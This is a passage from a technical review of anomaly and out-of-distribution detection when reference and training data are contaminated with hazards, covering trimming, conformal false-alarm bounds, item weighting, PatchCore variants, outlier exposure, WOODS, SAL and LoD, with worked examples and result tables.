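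The hazards left in the reference set limit what a designer can guarantee about the false-alarm rate. A formula that Zhang and colleagues derive for the thresholds of prediction intervals implies that if a share δ of the remaining set is hazards, and δ is below the target rate α, the false-alarm rate in a large set lies between (α−δ)/(1−δ) and α/(1−δ). After 248 labels in the Gaussian example, 50 hazards remain among 9,850 images, or 0.51%, so the rate must lie between 0.49% and 1.005%. After 100 labels, the remaining share is 1.1%, which exceeds the target, so the false-alarm rate has no lower limit above zero. The formula does not apply to Naive-Trim, because that method also changes the distribution of the normal items.

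### Why a small clean set detected nothing

Small-Clean uses its labels to build a reference set with no hazards, but it never raised an alarm at a target of 1% because the smallest p-value possible with 50 reference items is 1/51, or 1.96%. A target of 1% requires at least 99 normal items.

At a target false-alarm rate of 2%, the method needs 49 normal items, so it works only if people find at most one hazard among the 50 images they label. With 5% contamination, the chance of this is about 28%. In the other 72% of cases, the detector again never raises an alarm. The average false-alarm rate of 0.6% in the tests therefore combines random draws where the rate is about 2% with draws where it is zero, since 28% of 2% is about 0.6%.

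Even when a small reference set is large enough to give a threshold, that threshold is unstable. On the network-traffic data, Small-Clean with 55 or more labels sometimes detected more hazards on average than a large clean set did. Bashari and colleagues attribute this to Small-Clean's false-alarm rate, which varied widely from one random sample to the next.

When the target is strict and only a few items can be labelled, these results favour labelling those with the highest scores. They aren't evidence against clean reference sets in general. A designer who can label several thousand random items gets both a valid threshold and an estimate of ε. Someone with a small clean set and a large contaminated one might use the small set to help clean the large one, but Bashari and colleagues leave open how to do this safely.

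### The distribution that trimming leaves

Whether trimming helps depends on which items it removes. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) studies a procedure that gives every reference item a trimming score and deletes those above a fixed cutoff. The trimming score may be the detector's own or a different one.

Wang calls the distribution of the remaining items the retained law. It differs from both the clean distribution and the contaminated one. The conformal guarantee holds exactly for a new input drawn from the retained law, but the normal inputs a detector receives come from the clean distribution. The designer therefore needs the scores to have nearly the same distribution under both.

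Let $k_0$ be the share of normal items that survive the trimming and $k_1$ the share of hazards that survive. The contamination rate after trimming is

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon k_1}{(1-\varepsilon)k_0 + \varepsilon k_1}$$

The effect of trimming depends on the ratio $k_1/k_0$. If trimming keeps hazards much less often than normal items, ε′ is much smaller than ε. If it keeps both at the same rate, ε′ equals ε, however many items the designer deletes.

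Suppose trimming the earlier pool of 10,000 images, which includes 200 hazards, keeps 99% of the normal images and 10% of the hazards. The remaining set has 9,702 normal images and 20 hazards, so ε′ is 0.21%. If trimming does not change the distribution of detector scores within either group, the threshold falls from 3.11 to 2.39. The false-alarm rate becomes 0.85% and the miss rate 27%, close to the results with a clean set.

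If the trimming score is useless and keeps 95% of each group, deleting 500 images leaves 9,310 normal images and 190 hazards. The contamination rate is still 2%, and the miss rate is still 54.5%.

Trimming can also do harm by changing the normal part of the reference set. Write $F(t)$ for the share of normal items with a detector score of at most $t$, and $F_{\text{kept}}(t)$ for the same share among the normal items that survive. Let $K$ be 1 for a normal item that survives and 0 for one that does not. Wang shows that

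$$F_{\text{kept}}(t) - F(t) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{s \le t\},\,K)}{k_0}$$

The covariance is positive when normal items with low detector scores are more likely to survive. The surviving items then have lower scores than normal items overall, which lowers the threshold and raises the false-alarm rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 normal images score above the correct 1% threshold, and trimming deletes 500 images. If the deletions are unrelated to the detector's score, they include about five of the 100, and the other 95 are still 1% of the remaining 9,500 images. If the deletions include 50 of the 100, only 0.53% of the remaining images score above the correct threshold. A new threshold set to flag 1% of the remaining images is therefore too low.

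The distortion is at most $1-k_0$, the share of normal items deleted. Trimming by the detector's own score reaches this maximum because every deleted item scores higher than every item kept. Deleting 5% of a clean pool therefore raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5.95%.

A good trimming score therefore has to distinguish hazards from normal items and, among normal items, be unrelated to the detector's score. This is easier in Wang's regression problems than with camera images. In regression, the trimming score can use the inputs alone, while the conformal score measures prediction error. An OOD detector's score is a function of the image, so a trimming score computed from the same image will often be related to it.

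### From prediction sets to alarms

Wang's results concern the coverage of prediction sets. For a detector, coverage is one minus the false-alarm rate, so 87% coverage means a 13% false-alarm rate. Coverage does not determine the miss rate, which can't be measured on Wang's test data because they contain no contaminating items.

Most of Wang's theorems concern coverage that is too low, which means too many false alarms. High-scoring hazards make coverage too high, an error Wang bounds separately. If trimming leaves the normal scores unchanged and the set is large, coverage can exceed its target by at most ε′. In the example with good separation, the false-alarm rate must then be at least 0.79%, and it is actually 0.85%. Without separation, ε′ is twice the target false-alarm rate, so the bound is useless. Neither bound limits misses, which depend on how many hazards score close to the threshold.

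### Wang's experiments

The main experiment used a simulated regression problem with 320 reference items, 20% contamination and a target equivalent to 10% false alarms. The contaminating inputs lay far from the clean ones, but the model predicted their responses well, so their conformal scores were low and lowered the threshold. The trimming score, fitted on separate clean data, rose with an input's distance from the clean inputs.

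The false-alarm rate, averaged over 100 repetitions, was 12.9% without trimming and 10.2% with a clean reference set. Cutoffs that deleted about 5%, 2.5% and 1% of the clean items reduced it to 11.4%, 10.9% and 10.5%, respectively. All three cutoffs kept fewer than three in 10,000 of the contaminating items, so the more severe ones brought no further benefit from cleaning and only removed more of the clean items with large prediction errors.

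In another simulation, with 800 reference items and 30% contamination, Wang gradually moved the contaminating inputs away from the clean ones. At zero separation, the selected rule was not to trim.

| Separation | Contaminating items kept | Contamination after trimming | False-alarm rate (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30.0% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 17.5% | 11.9% |
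| 4 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 9.9% |

The false-alarm rate approached its target only when trimming removed most of the contaminating items, as the formula for ε′ predicts.

A different test more closely resembles the problem of hazards in a detector's reference set. Wang corrupted only the responses, so the contaminating items had large prediction errors but ordinary inputs. The threshold rose, and the false-alarm rate fell to 2.8% with 10% contamination and 0.02% with 20%, against the same target of 10%. Trimming by a score based on the inputs did not help, because the score could not distinguish the corrupted items. A detector with a threshold that high would miss many hazards.

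Wang also used real records from the 2018 American Community Survey to predict whether people were employed. Records from California were the clean data, and records from Texas, New York and Florida were the contamination, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Trimming with three common anomaly scores kept about 95% of both groups, so the contamination rate barely changed. For every combination of source and rate, trimming changed average coverage by at most 0.05 percentage points.

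This result confirms that common anomaly scores may fail to separate real groups, but it is a weak test of the damage contamination can do. The other states' records had little effect on the threshold. Coverage was already close to its target before trimming, and even removing those records perfectly hardly changed it.

A small clean set worked much better in these tests than Small-Clean did on images. Against a target of 90%, Wang's coverage was 91.7% with 32 clean records and 89.7% with 512. A 10% false-alarm target needs only nine reference items, compared with 99 for a 1% target. When Wang instead used the clean records to choose among trimming rules, the procedure selected no trimming every time.

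The contaminated pool alone does not determine how much to trim. In an example adapted from Wang, 20 of 100 items are contaminating and 50 have high scores. Those 50 could be 40 of the 80 clean items and 10 of the contaminating ones, or 50 clean items and none of the contaminating ones. The pool looks the same in both cases, but 50% of the clean items have high scores in the first and 62.5% in the second. Knowing ε exactly does not remove this ambiguity, so a numerical guarantee requires further assumptions or independently labelled data.

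### Trimming by the detector's own score

Naive-Trim and Label-Trim both use the detector's score to pick out suspicious items. They therefore remove hazards the detector detects and leave those it misses in the reference set.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 200 ladders, with scores centred on 6, and 100 grey tarpaulins that score just like ordinary road. Without trimming, a target false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold near 6, and the detector misses about half of all ladders. Deleting the 200 highest-scoring images removes about 198 of the ladders. The threshold then falls almost to the value it would have in a pool with no hazards, and the detector catches nearly every new ladder.

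Trimming does not help the detector catch tarpaulins, which score like ordinary road. Only about two of the 200 deleted images score that way, so almost certainly all 100 tarpaulins remain in the reference set, and the detector still misses about 99% of new ones. Trimming did repair the threshold, but the remaining misses come from the scores. An engineer who reviewed the deleted images might reasonably overlook this problem, because 99% of them would be hazards. Hazards that score lower than most normal inputs, as the helicopter might under a confidence score, would even make up a slightly larger share of the set after trimming.

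A trimming score from another source could find some of these hazards. Engineers cleaning a recording can use information the detector lacks on the road, such as later frames that show a distant object up close or a driver's report of an obstacle. But any extra information that is available during driving would be more useful in the detector itself, where it could also help catch new hazards.

Contamination in the training data can also worsen the ranking used for trimming. Bashari and colleagues trained their detectors on data with the same share of hazards as the reference set. On the space-shuttle data, the detector became worse at telling hazards from normal items as that share rose, and so worse at choosing which items people should label. On the images, detection with a clean reference set hardly changed, but there the contaminated training set only determined the level at which ReAct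 caps a pre-trained network's activations. Contamination could do more harm to a detector that learns what is normal entirely from contaminated images.

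## Training the detector on images wrongly assumed to be normal

Hazards among the training images lower the scores of later hazards of the same kind, whereas hazards in a reference set change only the threshold. How the scores are lowered depends on whether the detector reconstructs images or stores them.

### How a detector absorbs hazards

A reconstruction detector contains a network, often an autoencoder, that compresses each image and then rebuilds it. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Because the network practises only on its training images, it should rebuild familiar things accurately and unfamiliar things badly. Training minimises the average error over the pool, which is

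$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{mean error on normal images} + \varepsilon\times\text{mean error on hazards}$$

Training therefore also reduces the error on hazards, which serves as their anomaly score. Networks tend to fit common patterns before rare ones, so the hazards' scores may stay high for a while and fall later. In *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a factory-inspection detector on images that included defective products. Its ability to recognise defective images levelled off after about 500 training steps, while its ability to outline the defects rose at first and then fell substantially. A designer would need labelled defects to find the best moment to stop training.

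A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of its training images, including those of any hazards. Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, and the training set holds four images of ordinary road, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A new image of ordinary road at (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.71 from its nearest neighbour, and a new image of a ladder at (6, 5) lies 6.40 from its own, so any threshold between these distances separates the two images.

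Adding one ladder at (6.3, 5.4) to the training set lowers the new ladder's score from 6.40 to 0.5, because the two ladders are 0.5 apart. The new ladder now scores below the ordinary road, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the road. A mattress at (−5, 4) would still score 5.83, because the training ladder is far from it.

Using a more distant neighbour gives some protection. With the 50th nearest neighbour, which Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a handful of stored ladder images would hardly matter. Fifty would, even though they would make up only 0.1% of the 50,000 training images. The road camera from the earlier examples would collect fifty pictures of a ladder in five seconds.

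### Why a new threshold cannot repair the scores

Suppose contaminated training lowers the mean hazard score in the earlier Gaussian example from 3 to 1. The AUROC falls from 98.3% to 76%. With a clean reference set and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate rises from 25% to 91%. The designer could bring the miss rate back to 25% by lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 0.33, but the detector would then flag 37% of normal inputs.

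A threshold splits inputs by score but does not change their ranking. If training has left hazards ranked among the normal inputs, any threshold will miss many hazards or flag many normal inputs.

The damage can also hide the usual symptom of a contaminated reference set, a false-alarm rate well below target. If these lower-scoring hazards make up 2% of the reference set, the false-alarm rate is 0.85%, close to the target, whereas it was 0.09% when hazard scores centred on 3. The detector still misses 92% of hazards. Trimming the reference set would help little, because few hazards now score near the top.

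### Weighting the training items

The repair has to take place during training or before it. Li, Kang and Kim (2025), in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, designed a framework that wraps around existing detectors. It trains the detector in rounds and gives each training item a weight, which controls how much that item contributes to the training loss. The supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* describes the weighting as follows:

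1. Every item starts with a weight of 1, as in ordinary training.
2. As training proceeds, the current detector scores all the training items, and the framework rescales the scores to a common range.
3. The framework estimates the share of hazards in the pool and places a dividing point on the scores to match that share.
4. Items well below the dividing point receive a weight near 1, and items well above it a weight near 0. Close to the point, where mistakes are most likely, the weight changes along a smooth curve.
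5. The weights move gradually from the uniform starting values to this curve over the course of training.
6. Training stops when the estimated share of hazards settles.

The fifth step changes the weights gradually because early scores are unreliable. A normal image of an unusual scene may score high at first, and if it lost its weight immediately, the detector would have little chance to learn it. Hazards do limited harm in the meantime because the normal majority dominates early training.

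An older method called IAD centres its weight curve on the median score, so it treats half of the items as suspicious whatever the contamination rate. In a pool of 10,000 images with 100 hazards, it would treat at least 4,900 normal images as suspicious.

Some detectors also learn from examples of what to reject, which they usually have to synthesise. For these detectors, the framework's weights range from −1 to 1. A negative weight reverses an item's effect, so training makes the network fit it worse. Real hazards in the pool can then serve as examples of what to reject, but a normal image given a negative weight does more harm than one given a weight of zero.

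Li and colleagues contaminated the training data with images from the same dataset as the test hazards. In one experiment, the normal images were handwritten digits (MNIST) and the hazards were handwritten letters (EMNIST). The table gives the AUROC for two detectors, DB and VOS, which both used a variational autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images and estimates how probable they are.

| Hazards in training | DB alone | DB with IAD | DB with the framework | VOS alone | VOS with IAD | VOS with the framework |
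|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.1% | 85.6% | 91.4% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 75.7% | 82.9% | 88.6% | 82.3% | 88.6% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 59.2% | 76.5% | 82.4% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 52.1% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 60.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

With clean training data, both detectors reached 100% after rounding, which is surprisingly high given that the letters include O and I. With one letter per hundred training images, DB lost about 22 points, and the framework recovered 13 of them. With 10% letters, DB without the framework was barely better than guessing, while VOS lost about 40 points, roughly half of which the framework recovered.

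Contamination did less damage on photographs, where the detector was less accurate even after clean training. With ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories, as the normal data and pictures from iNaturalist as hazards, a classifier-based detector called G-ODIN had an AUROC of 65.3% after clean training. Contamination of 1% reduced this to 60.4%, and the framework raised it to 64.8%, recovering most of the loss. But even the clean detector ranked a random hazard above a random normal image only about two times in three, so while the result is good evidence for the weighting, it is weak evidence that the resulting detector could protect a vehicle.

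When the pool was clean, the framework lowered the AUROC by at most 0.1 points in the comparisons on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, while IAD lowered it by up to 1.8 points.

The framework misses hazards that score like normal images from the start, as does trimming by the detector's own score. These hazards keep a weight near 1, and each further round of training fits the detector to them more closely. The experiments use hazards from only one source at a time, so they don't test pools containing both a kind of hazard that is easy to tell from normal images and a kind that is hard to tell from them.

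### Wrong labels on normal images

Researchers also study another kind of "noisy" training data, in which normal images have the wrong labels, such as a car labelled "pedestrian". Wrong labels can weaken a detector that relies on a classifier, because the classifier may become less confident about ordinary cars, and the cars' scores may rise towards those of hazards. Correcting the car's label solves this problem, but a hazard such as a ladder doesn't belong in the training set under any label. The two problems can occur together, as when Li and colleagues gave their contaminating images random labels from the normal categories. They also tried Co-teaching, a method for handling wrong labels in which two networks select training items for each other. In the ImageNet-1k test with G-ODIN, it raised the AUROC from 60.4% to 63.5%, compared with 64.8% for the framework.

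### Defective products in inspection data

Researchers have measured contaminated training in more detail in factory inspection, because the field's public image collections come with every defect outlined. MVTec AD, the most common collection, covers 15 kinds of object and surface and has 3,629 normal training images. VisA covers 12 kinds of object. Detectors for factory inspection usually score an image patch by patch, since a scratch or crack may occupy a tiny part of it.

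PatchCore, a widely used nearest-neighbour detector, stores a selection of patches from the training images. The usual selection rule repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already selected. This covers the variety of normal patches efficiently, but it also tends to pick the unusual patches that show defects.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SoftPatch+*, added defective images to the training sets of several detectors, including PatchCore. In the "no overlap" test, they removed the added images from the test set. In the "overlap" test, they kept the original images in the test set and added slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies to the training set. On MVTec AD with 10% contamination, PatchCore's AUROC was 98.4% without overlap and 77.8% with it, compared with about 99% after training on clean data.

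PatchCore still recognised most defective images it had not stored, even when its memory contained other defects of the same product, but it failed on near-copies of the images it had stored. For hazelnuts in the overlap test, the AUROC was 40.6%, worse than guessing, so defective nuts tended to score lower than good ones, just as the ladder scored lower than the road.

In the no-overlap test, however, contaminated training data made PatchCore worse at locating defects in some products. Wang and colleagues found that its pixel-level AUROC, which measures how well it locates defects within an image, was 84.2% for metal nuts, compared with 98.4% after training on clean data. The losses for cables and transistors were similar.

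Which test is more realistic depends on how hazards recur. Wang and colleagues defend the overlap test by arguing that defects on a production line often look alike. On a road, successive frames of one ladder are nearly identical, but a different ladder on another road may look very different. If the same ladder appeared in both the training and test recordings, the evaluation would resemble the overlap test.

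SoftPatch, the group's fix, measures how isolated each patch is compared with its neighbours and deletes the most isolated 15% before PatchCore selects patches. Deleting patches instead of whole images keeps the normal parts of a defective image available for training. SoftPatch also multiplies the distance to each remaining stored patch by that patch's outlier score, so a close match with a suspicious patch counts for less. With 10% contamination, its AUROC was 98.6% without overlap and 98.1% with it. However, the researchers found defects resembling normal patches in the cleaned training set.

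Safarov and colleagues tested higher contamination rates on MVTec AD, again leaving the contaminating images in the test set. The table gives the image-level AUROC for several detectors, each trained on all 15 kinds of product at once.

| Detector | No defects in training | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly (reconstruction) | 99.6% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 87.4% |
| SoftPatch | 98.8% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
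| FUN-AD | 81.9% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Dinomaly with MeDS | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

FUN-AD improves with contamination because it trains a classifier on presumed normal and presumed defective items. When the pool contains no defects, FUN-AD still labels some normal items as defective and trains on those wrong labels. A designer who doesn't know whether the pool contains defects therefore can't assume that a method built for contaminated data is safer.

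Safarov and colleagues' method, MeDS, builds 100 memories, each containing a random 10% of the training patches, and averages a new patch's nearest-neighbour distances across them. If the training set holds $j$ close matches to a new defect, the probability that a given memory contains none of them is about $0.9^j$. For one match, that is 90%, so the defect usually still scores high. Ordinary patches have so many close matches that nearly every memory contains some, so they score low. A second network learns to reproduce the averaged scores and then continues training on the images that look cleanest, starting with the half that score below the median.

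This filter weakens when similar images recur. With twenty close matches, only 12% of the memories contain none of them, and with fifty, about 0.5% do. The theorem behind MeDS assumes that, at every distance, a normal patch has at least as many training patches around it as a defective one. Fifty nearly identical frames of a ladder could violate that assumption. The strong results at 40% contamination therefore apply to a pool of many varied defects and may not carry over to a much smaller share of hazards in which one object appears repeatedly.

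### Adding a few labelled defects

Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, assume the designer doesn't know the contamination rate but has a few verified defects, ten per product in the main tests. They train a network on the contaminated pool, these ten images and artificial defects made by pasting textures onto normal images. Training pushes the scores of supposedly normal images towards zero and those of known defects to at least five standard deviations above it. The method gives less weight to items with unusually high losses, because a supposedly normal image that scores like a defect may be an unlabelled defect.

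The final score combines the deviation score from this training, the uncertainty of a classifier that separates normal from defective images, and a cue from a map of suspicious pixels. Das and Bhuyan compared the method with PatchCore and with ADL, their earlier method on which it builds. The contaminating images were noisy copies of defective test images.

| Method | MVTec AD, 10% | MVTec AD, 20% | VisA, 10% | VisA, 20% |
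|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-cue | 95.7% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| ADL | 92.4% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 80.7% |
| PatchCore | 80.5% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 65.6% |

The lead over the other methods may come more from the labelled defects than from combining the cues. In a separate test on MVTec AD at 10% contamination, the deviation score alone reached 94.1%, and all three cues together reached 95.5%. The uncertainty cue alone reached only 62.2%. Its formula gives the highest values when the classifier is least certain, so a defect that the classifier recognises with certainty gets a low value.

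Extra labels helped most up to about ten per product. That is encouraging for a factory, where the same faults return. Ten labelled road hazards would cover a far smaller share of what a car might meet, and the experiments don't test whether labels for one kind of hazard help find other kinds in the unlabelled pool.

### Watching reconstructions early in training

A designer can clean the data first and then train any detector on the result, without changing how the detector trains. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Bopeto, which needs no estimate of the contamination rate. Bopeto trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds, while the reconstructions are still changing quickly. After each round, it measures how similar every item is to its reconstruction and records the change in similarity since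 the previous round. The standard deviation of these changes is the item's cleaning score.

Suppose the similarity for a normal item rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The changes are all 0.1, so their standard deviation is zero. For a hazard, the similarity might go from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.6 and up to 0.8. Both items end with the same similarity, but the hazard's changes have a standard deviation of 0.14. Bopeto then applies an ordinary outlier detector, such as an isolation forest, to these cleaning scores and deletes the items with unusual scores.

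Six of the ten data sets were tables of numbers: four from network security, one from card payments and one from heart recordings. The other four were image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10, MVTec AD and VisA), none of which contained road scenes. Masakuna and colleagues report that training on the cleaned data improved the detectors' F1 by an average of 11.2%. Bopeto kept at least 90% of the normal items, but it detected the hazards poorly once they exceeded about 23% of the pool. It also deleted items from uncontaminated pools.

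The benefit varied greatly with the detector. For a plain autoencoder, the average F1 did not change on four of the six tabular data sets. For local outlier factor, which compares each new item with its stored neighbours, F1 on one set of network traffic rose from 0.22 to 0.56. This pattern fits the idea that anomalies in the training data do the most harm to detectors that store that data. The evidence on images is less clear because the paper's two summaries of the results disagree. For the autoencoder on VisA, for instance, one shows no improvement in F1 and the other shows an improvement of 0.04.

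Cleaning can also continue throughout training. In *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026) keep a slowly changing copy of the network and use it to drop improbable items before each training step. On contaminated tabular data, this raised their detector's average precision-recall score from 0.188 to 0.343, on a scale from 0 to 1. That was the highest score of the 14 methods compared, but still far from reliable detection.

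Both kinds of cleaning can miss hazards that resemble normal data. Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that Bopeto misses some anomalies, and on one set of network traffic it had difficulty telling attacks from ordinary activity. Bopeto deletes only items whose reconstructions change in an unusual way. If an autoencoder learned to reconstruct a grey tarpaulin as steadily as the road around it, the tarpaulin would stay in the training images, and the detector would then treat tarpaulins as road.

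## Using unlabelled deployment data as a source of outliers

A designer who has a separate set of labelled normal images can use the hazards in the unlabelled pool instead of removing them, by training the detector to distinguish the pool from the labelled set.

### Outlier exposure

The approach grew out of outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018. The designer collects a large set of images that show none of the known categories and trains the classifier on these outliers and the normal images together. On a normal image, the classifier learns to name the right category. On an outlier, it learns to spread its confidence evenly over all the categories. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, gives the loss, which can be written as

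$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x)\Big]$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to category $c$, $y$ is the correct category, $C$ is the number of categories and λ sets the weight of the outliers. After training, the detector flags an input as a hazard when the classifier's confidence is low, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector did.

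The loss assumes that the outlier set contains no normal images. Suppose a designer uses an uncleaned pool in which ε = 5% of the images are hazards, with ten categories and λ = 0.5. Cars now appear in both sets, so the classifier is trained both to label them correctly and to give them low confidence. Minimising the loss with unlimited data gives a confidence of 71% for an unmistakable car and 10% for a hazard. The detector could still separate the two, but only one in twenty of its outlier examples helps it recognise hazards, while the rest lower its confidence on normal images.

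### WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed WOODS in 2022 for pools that nobody has cleaned. It trains the detector to flag as much of the pool as possible while flagging at most a share α of the labelled normal images. This seems perverse when most of the pool is normal, but the mixture model explains why it works:

$$\text{share of pool flagged} = (1-\varepsilon)\times\text{false-alarm rate} + \varepsilon\times\text{detection rate}$$

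The same equation gave the upper limit on detection for contaminated reference sets, where the designer fixed the share of the pool flagged. WOODS instead limits the false-alarm rate to α, measured on the labelled images, and raises the share of the pool flagged. Once the false-alarm rate reaches α, that share can rise only if the detector catches more outliers.

In the pool of 10,000 images with 200 hazards, a detector that flags normal images at the limit of α = 1% will flag 98 of the 9,800 normal images, ignoring chance variation. A detector that flags 248 pool images in total has therefore caught 150 hazards, and one that flags 278 has caught 180. Training can use these totals to favour the better detector, even though nobody knows which images are the hazards.

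A network cannot learn directly from such counts, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves every count unchanged. WOODS therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve, the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, applied to the energy score. The equation in the proof still holds with this curve because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, so the smoothed losses for flagging an image and for passing it add up to one, as the shares do.

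WOODS also limits the classifier's loss on the labelled images so that the classifier keeps recognising cars and pedestrians. WOODS enforces both limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for breaking a limit and increases the penalty if the limit is still broken after a round of training.

### How much data rare hazards require

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound for a classifier with two known categories. With high probability, the smoothed miss rate satisfies

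$$\text{miss rate} \;\le\; \text{best achievable} + \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\,(e_n + e_m)$$

where $c$ is a constant, $e_n$ is the sampling error from having only $n$ labelled normal images, and $e_m$ is the sampling error from having only $m$ pool images. Both errors typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of images. If ε falls from 10% to 0.1%, the factor 1/ε grows a hundredfold, so the errors must be a hundred times smaller to give the same bound. That takes about 10,000 times the data.

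The requirement applies to the labelled images as well as the unlabelled pool. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used 25,000 labelled images, and 10,000 times as many would be 250 million.

One might expect a hundred times the data to be enough, since it would restore the number of hazards. The normal images are the reason it is not. Suppose a better detector catches an extra ten percentage points of the hazards, with α at 5%:

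| Pool size | ε | Extra hazards flagged | Typical chance variation in normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 22 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 100 | 218 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,180 |

With a million images, the pool again holds 1,000 hazards, but the improvement is smaller than the chance variation among the normal images. It takes 100 million images for the improvement to stand out as clearly as it did at ε = 10%. The bound is a guarantee for difficult cases, so WOODS may need far less data when hazards are easy to recognise, but a designer with one hazard per thousand frames can't rely on the theory.

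### What the first experiments measured

The WOODS experiments used half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as the labelled set and the other half as the normal part of the pool. The pool's outliers came from a set of 300,000 random web images, and the test hazards came from six other collections. For comparison, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used the same pools to test outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning, which trains the network to give outliers a high energy. The table shows the average FPR95.

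| Outliers in the pool | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.70% | 16.99% | 11.79% |
| 10% | 17.67% | 12.69% | 8.87% |
| 20% | 14.12% | 9.57% | 7.29% |
| 50% | 8.53% | 7.20% | 5.68% |
| 100% | 4.68% | 5.26% | 4.30% |

When the pool contained only outliers, the methods differed by about a percentage point. When outliers made up 5% of the pool, outlier exposure missed almost twice as many hazards as WOODS. It also did worse than CSI, a detector that used no pool and missed 15.85% of hazards. Training with an uncleaned pool can therefore give worse results than training a good detector on normal images alone.

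The researchers tested no outlier rate below 5%, and even the 5% test was easier than training on a real pool would be. For each training step, they drew a fresh batch of 128 images rather than sampling from a fixed pool, and made each image an outlier with probability ε. At 5%, a batch has about six outliers. If each of the 50 training rounds covered the labelled set once, the network would see some 60,000 outlier draws from a collection of 300,000. A fixed pool with 25,000 normal images and 5% hazards would hold only about 1,300 hazards, which the network would see repeatedly. The experiment therefore measures the effect of diluting the outliers, but hardly measures the effect of having few of them.

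### SAL: filter first, then train

WOODS trains on the whole pool. SAL, which Du and colleagues published in 2024, first picks out the images that look like outliers and trains only on those:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled normal images.
2. For each labelled image, compute the gradient of the loss, which is the list of changes to the network's weights that would alter the loss fastest. Average these lists to get a reference gradient.
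3. Compute a gradient for each pool image too, treating the classifier's own prediction as the right answer, and subtract the reference.
4. Find the direction along which these differences are largest in total. Mathematicians call it the top singular vector.
5. Score each pool image by the squared length of its difference along that direction.
6. Keep the images above a threshold as candidate outliers. The threshold can be the value that 95% of labelled normal images fall below.
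7. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled normal images from the candidates. This classifier is the detector.

Suppose a gradient had only two components. Normal images might differ from the reference by, say, (0.1, 0) or (−0.1, 0.1), and ladders by about (3, 4). The ladders dominate the total, so the top direction is close to (0.6, 0.8). A ladder scores 25 along this direction, and the first normal image scores 0.0036.

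The top direction points at the ladders only if there are enough of them. If normal gradients vary by a typical amount $s$ in some unrelated direction, perhaps because some scenes are brighter than others, and hardly vary towards the ladders, then the ladders' distance $d$ must satisfy $\varepsilon d^2 > (1-\varepsilon)s^2$. This requires $d$ to be more than three times $s$ at ε = 10%, and more than about 32 times $s$ at ε = 0.1%. If $d$ is smaller, the filter selects bright scenes.

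Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and photographs of textures as the hazards. The second-to-last column follows from their two error rates.

| ε | Hazards the filter missed | Normal images it kept as outliers | Normal share of the candidates | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 5.73% |
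| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 5.64% |

At ε = 5%, about half of the candidate outliers were normal, yet the final detector was almost as good as at ε = 50%. Normal candidates have counterparts in the labelled set that pull their scores back down, and hazards don't. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the method works when hazards are rare. If the filter had the same error rates at ε = 0.1% as at ε = 5%, it would select about six hazards and 310 normal images from a pool of 10,000, so 98% of the candidates would be normal.

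The quality of the filter matters. When Du and colleagues replaced their filtering score with GradNorm, an older score based on the overall size of a gradient, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 23.84%.

### LoD and Medix

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to choose a filter threshold. It gives every pool image the same made-up label, "category K+1", and trains an ordinary classifier on the K real categories plus this one. Ladders appear only in the pool, so the label causes no conflict for them. A car in the pool is labelled "K+1" while similar cars in the labelled set are labelled "car", so the network cannot fit both. LoD averages each pool image's loss over training and splits the averages into two groups with K-means clustering. The low-loss group becomes the candidate outliers, which are used to train a second classifier as in SAL.

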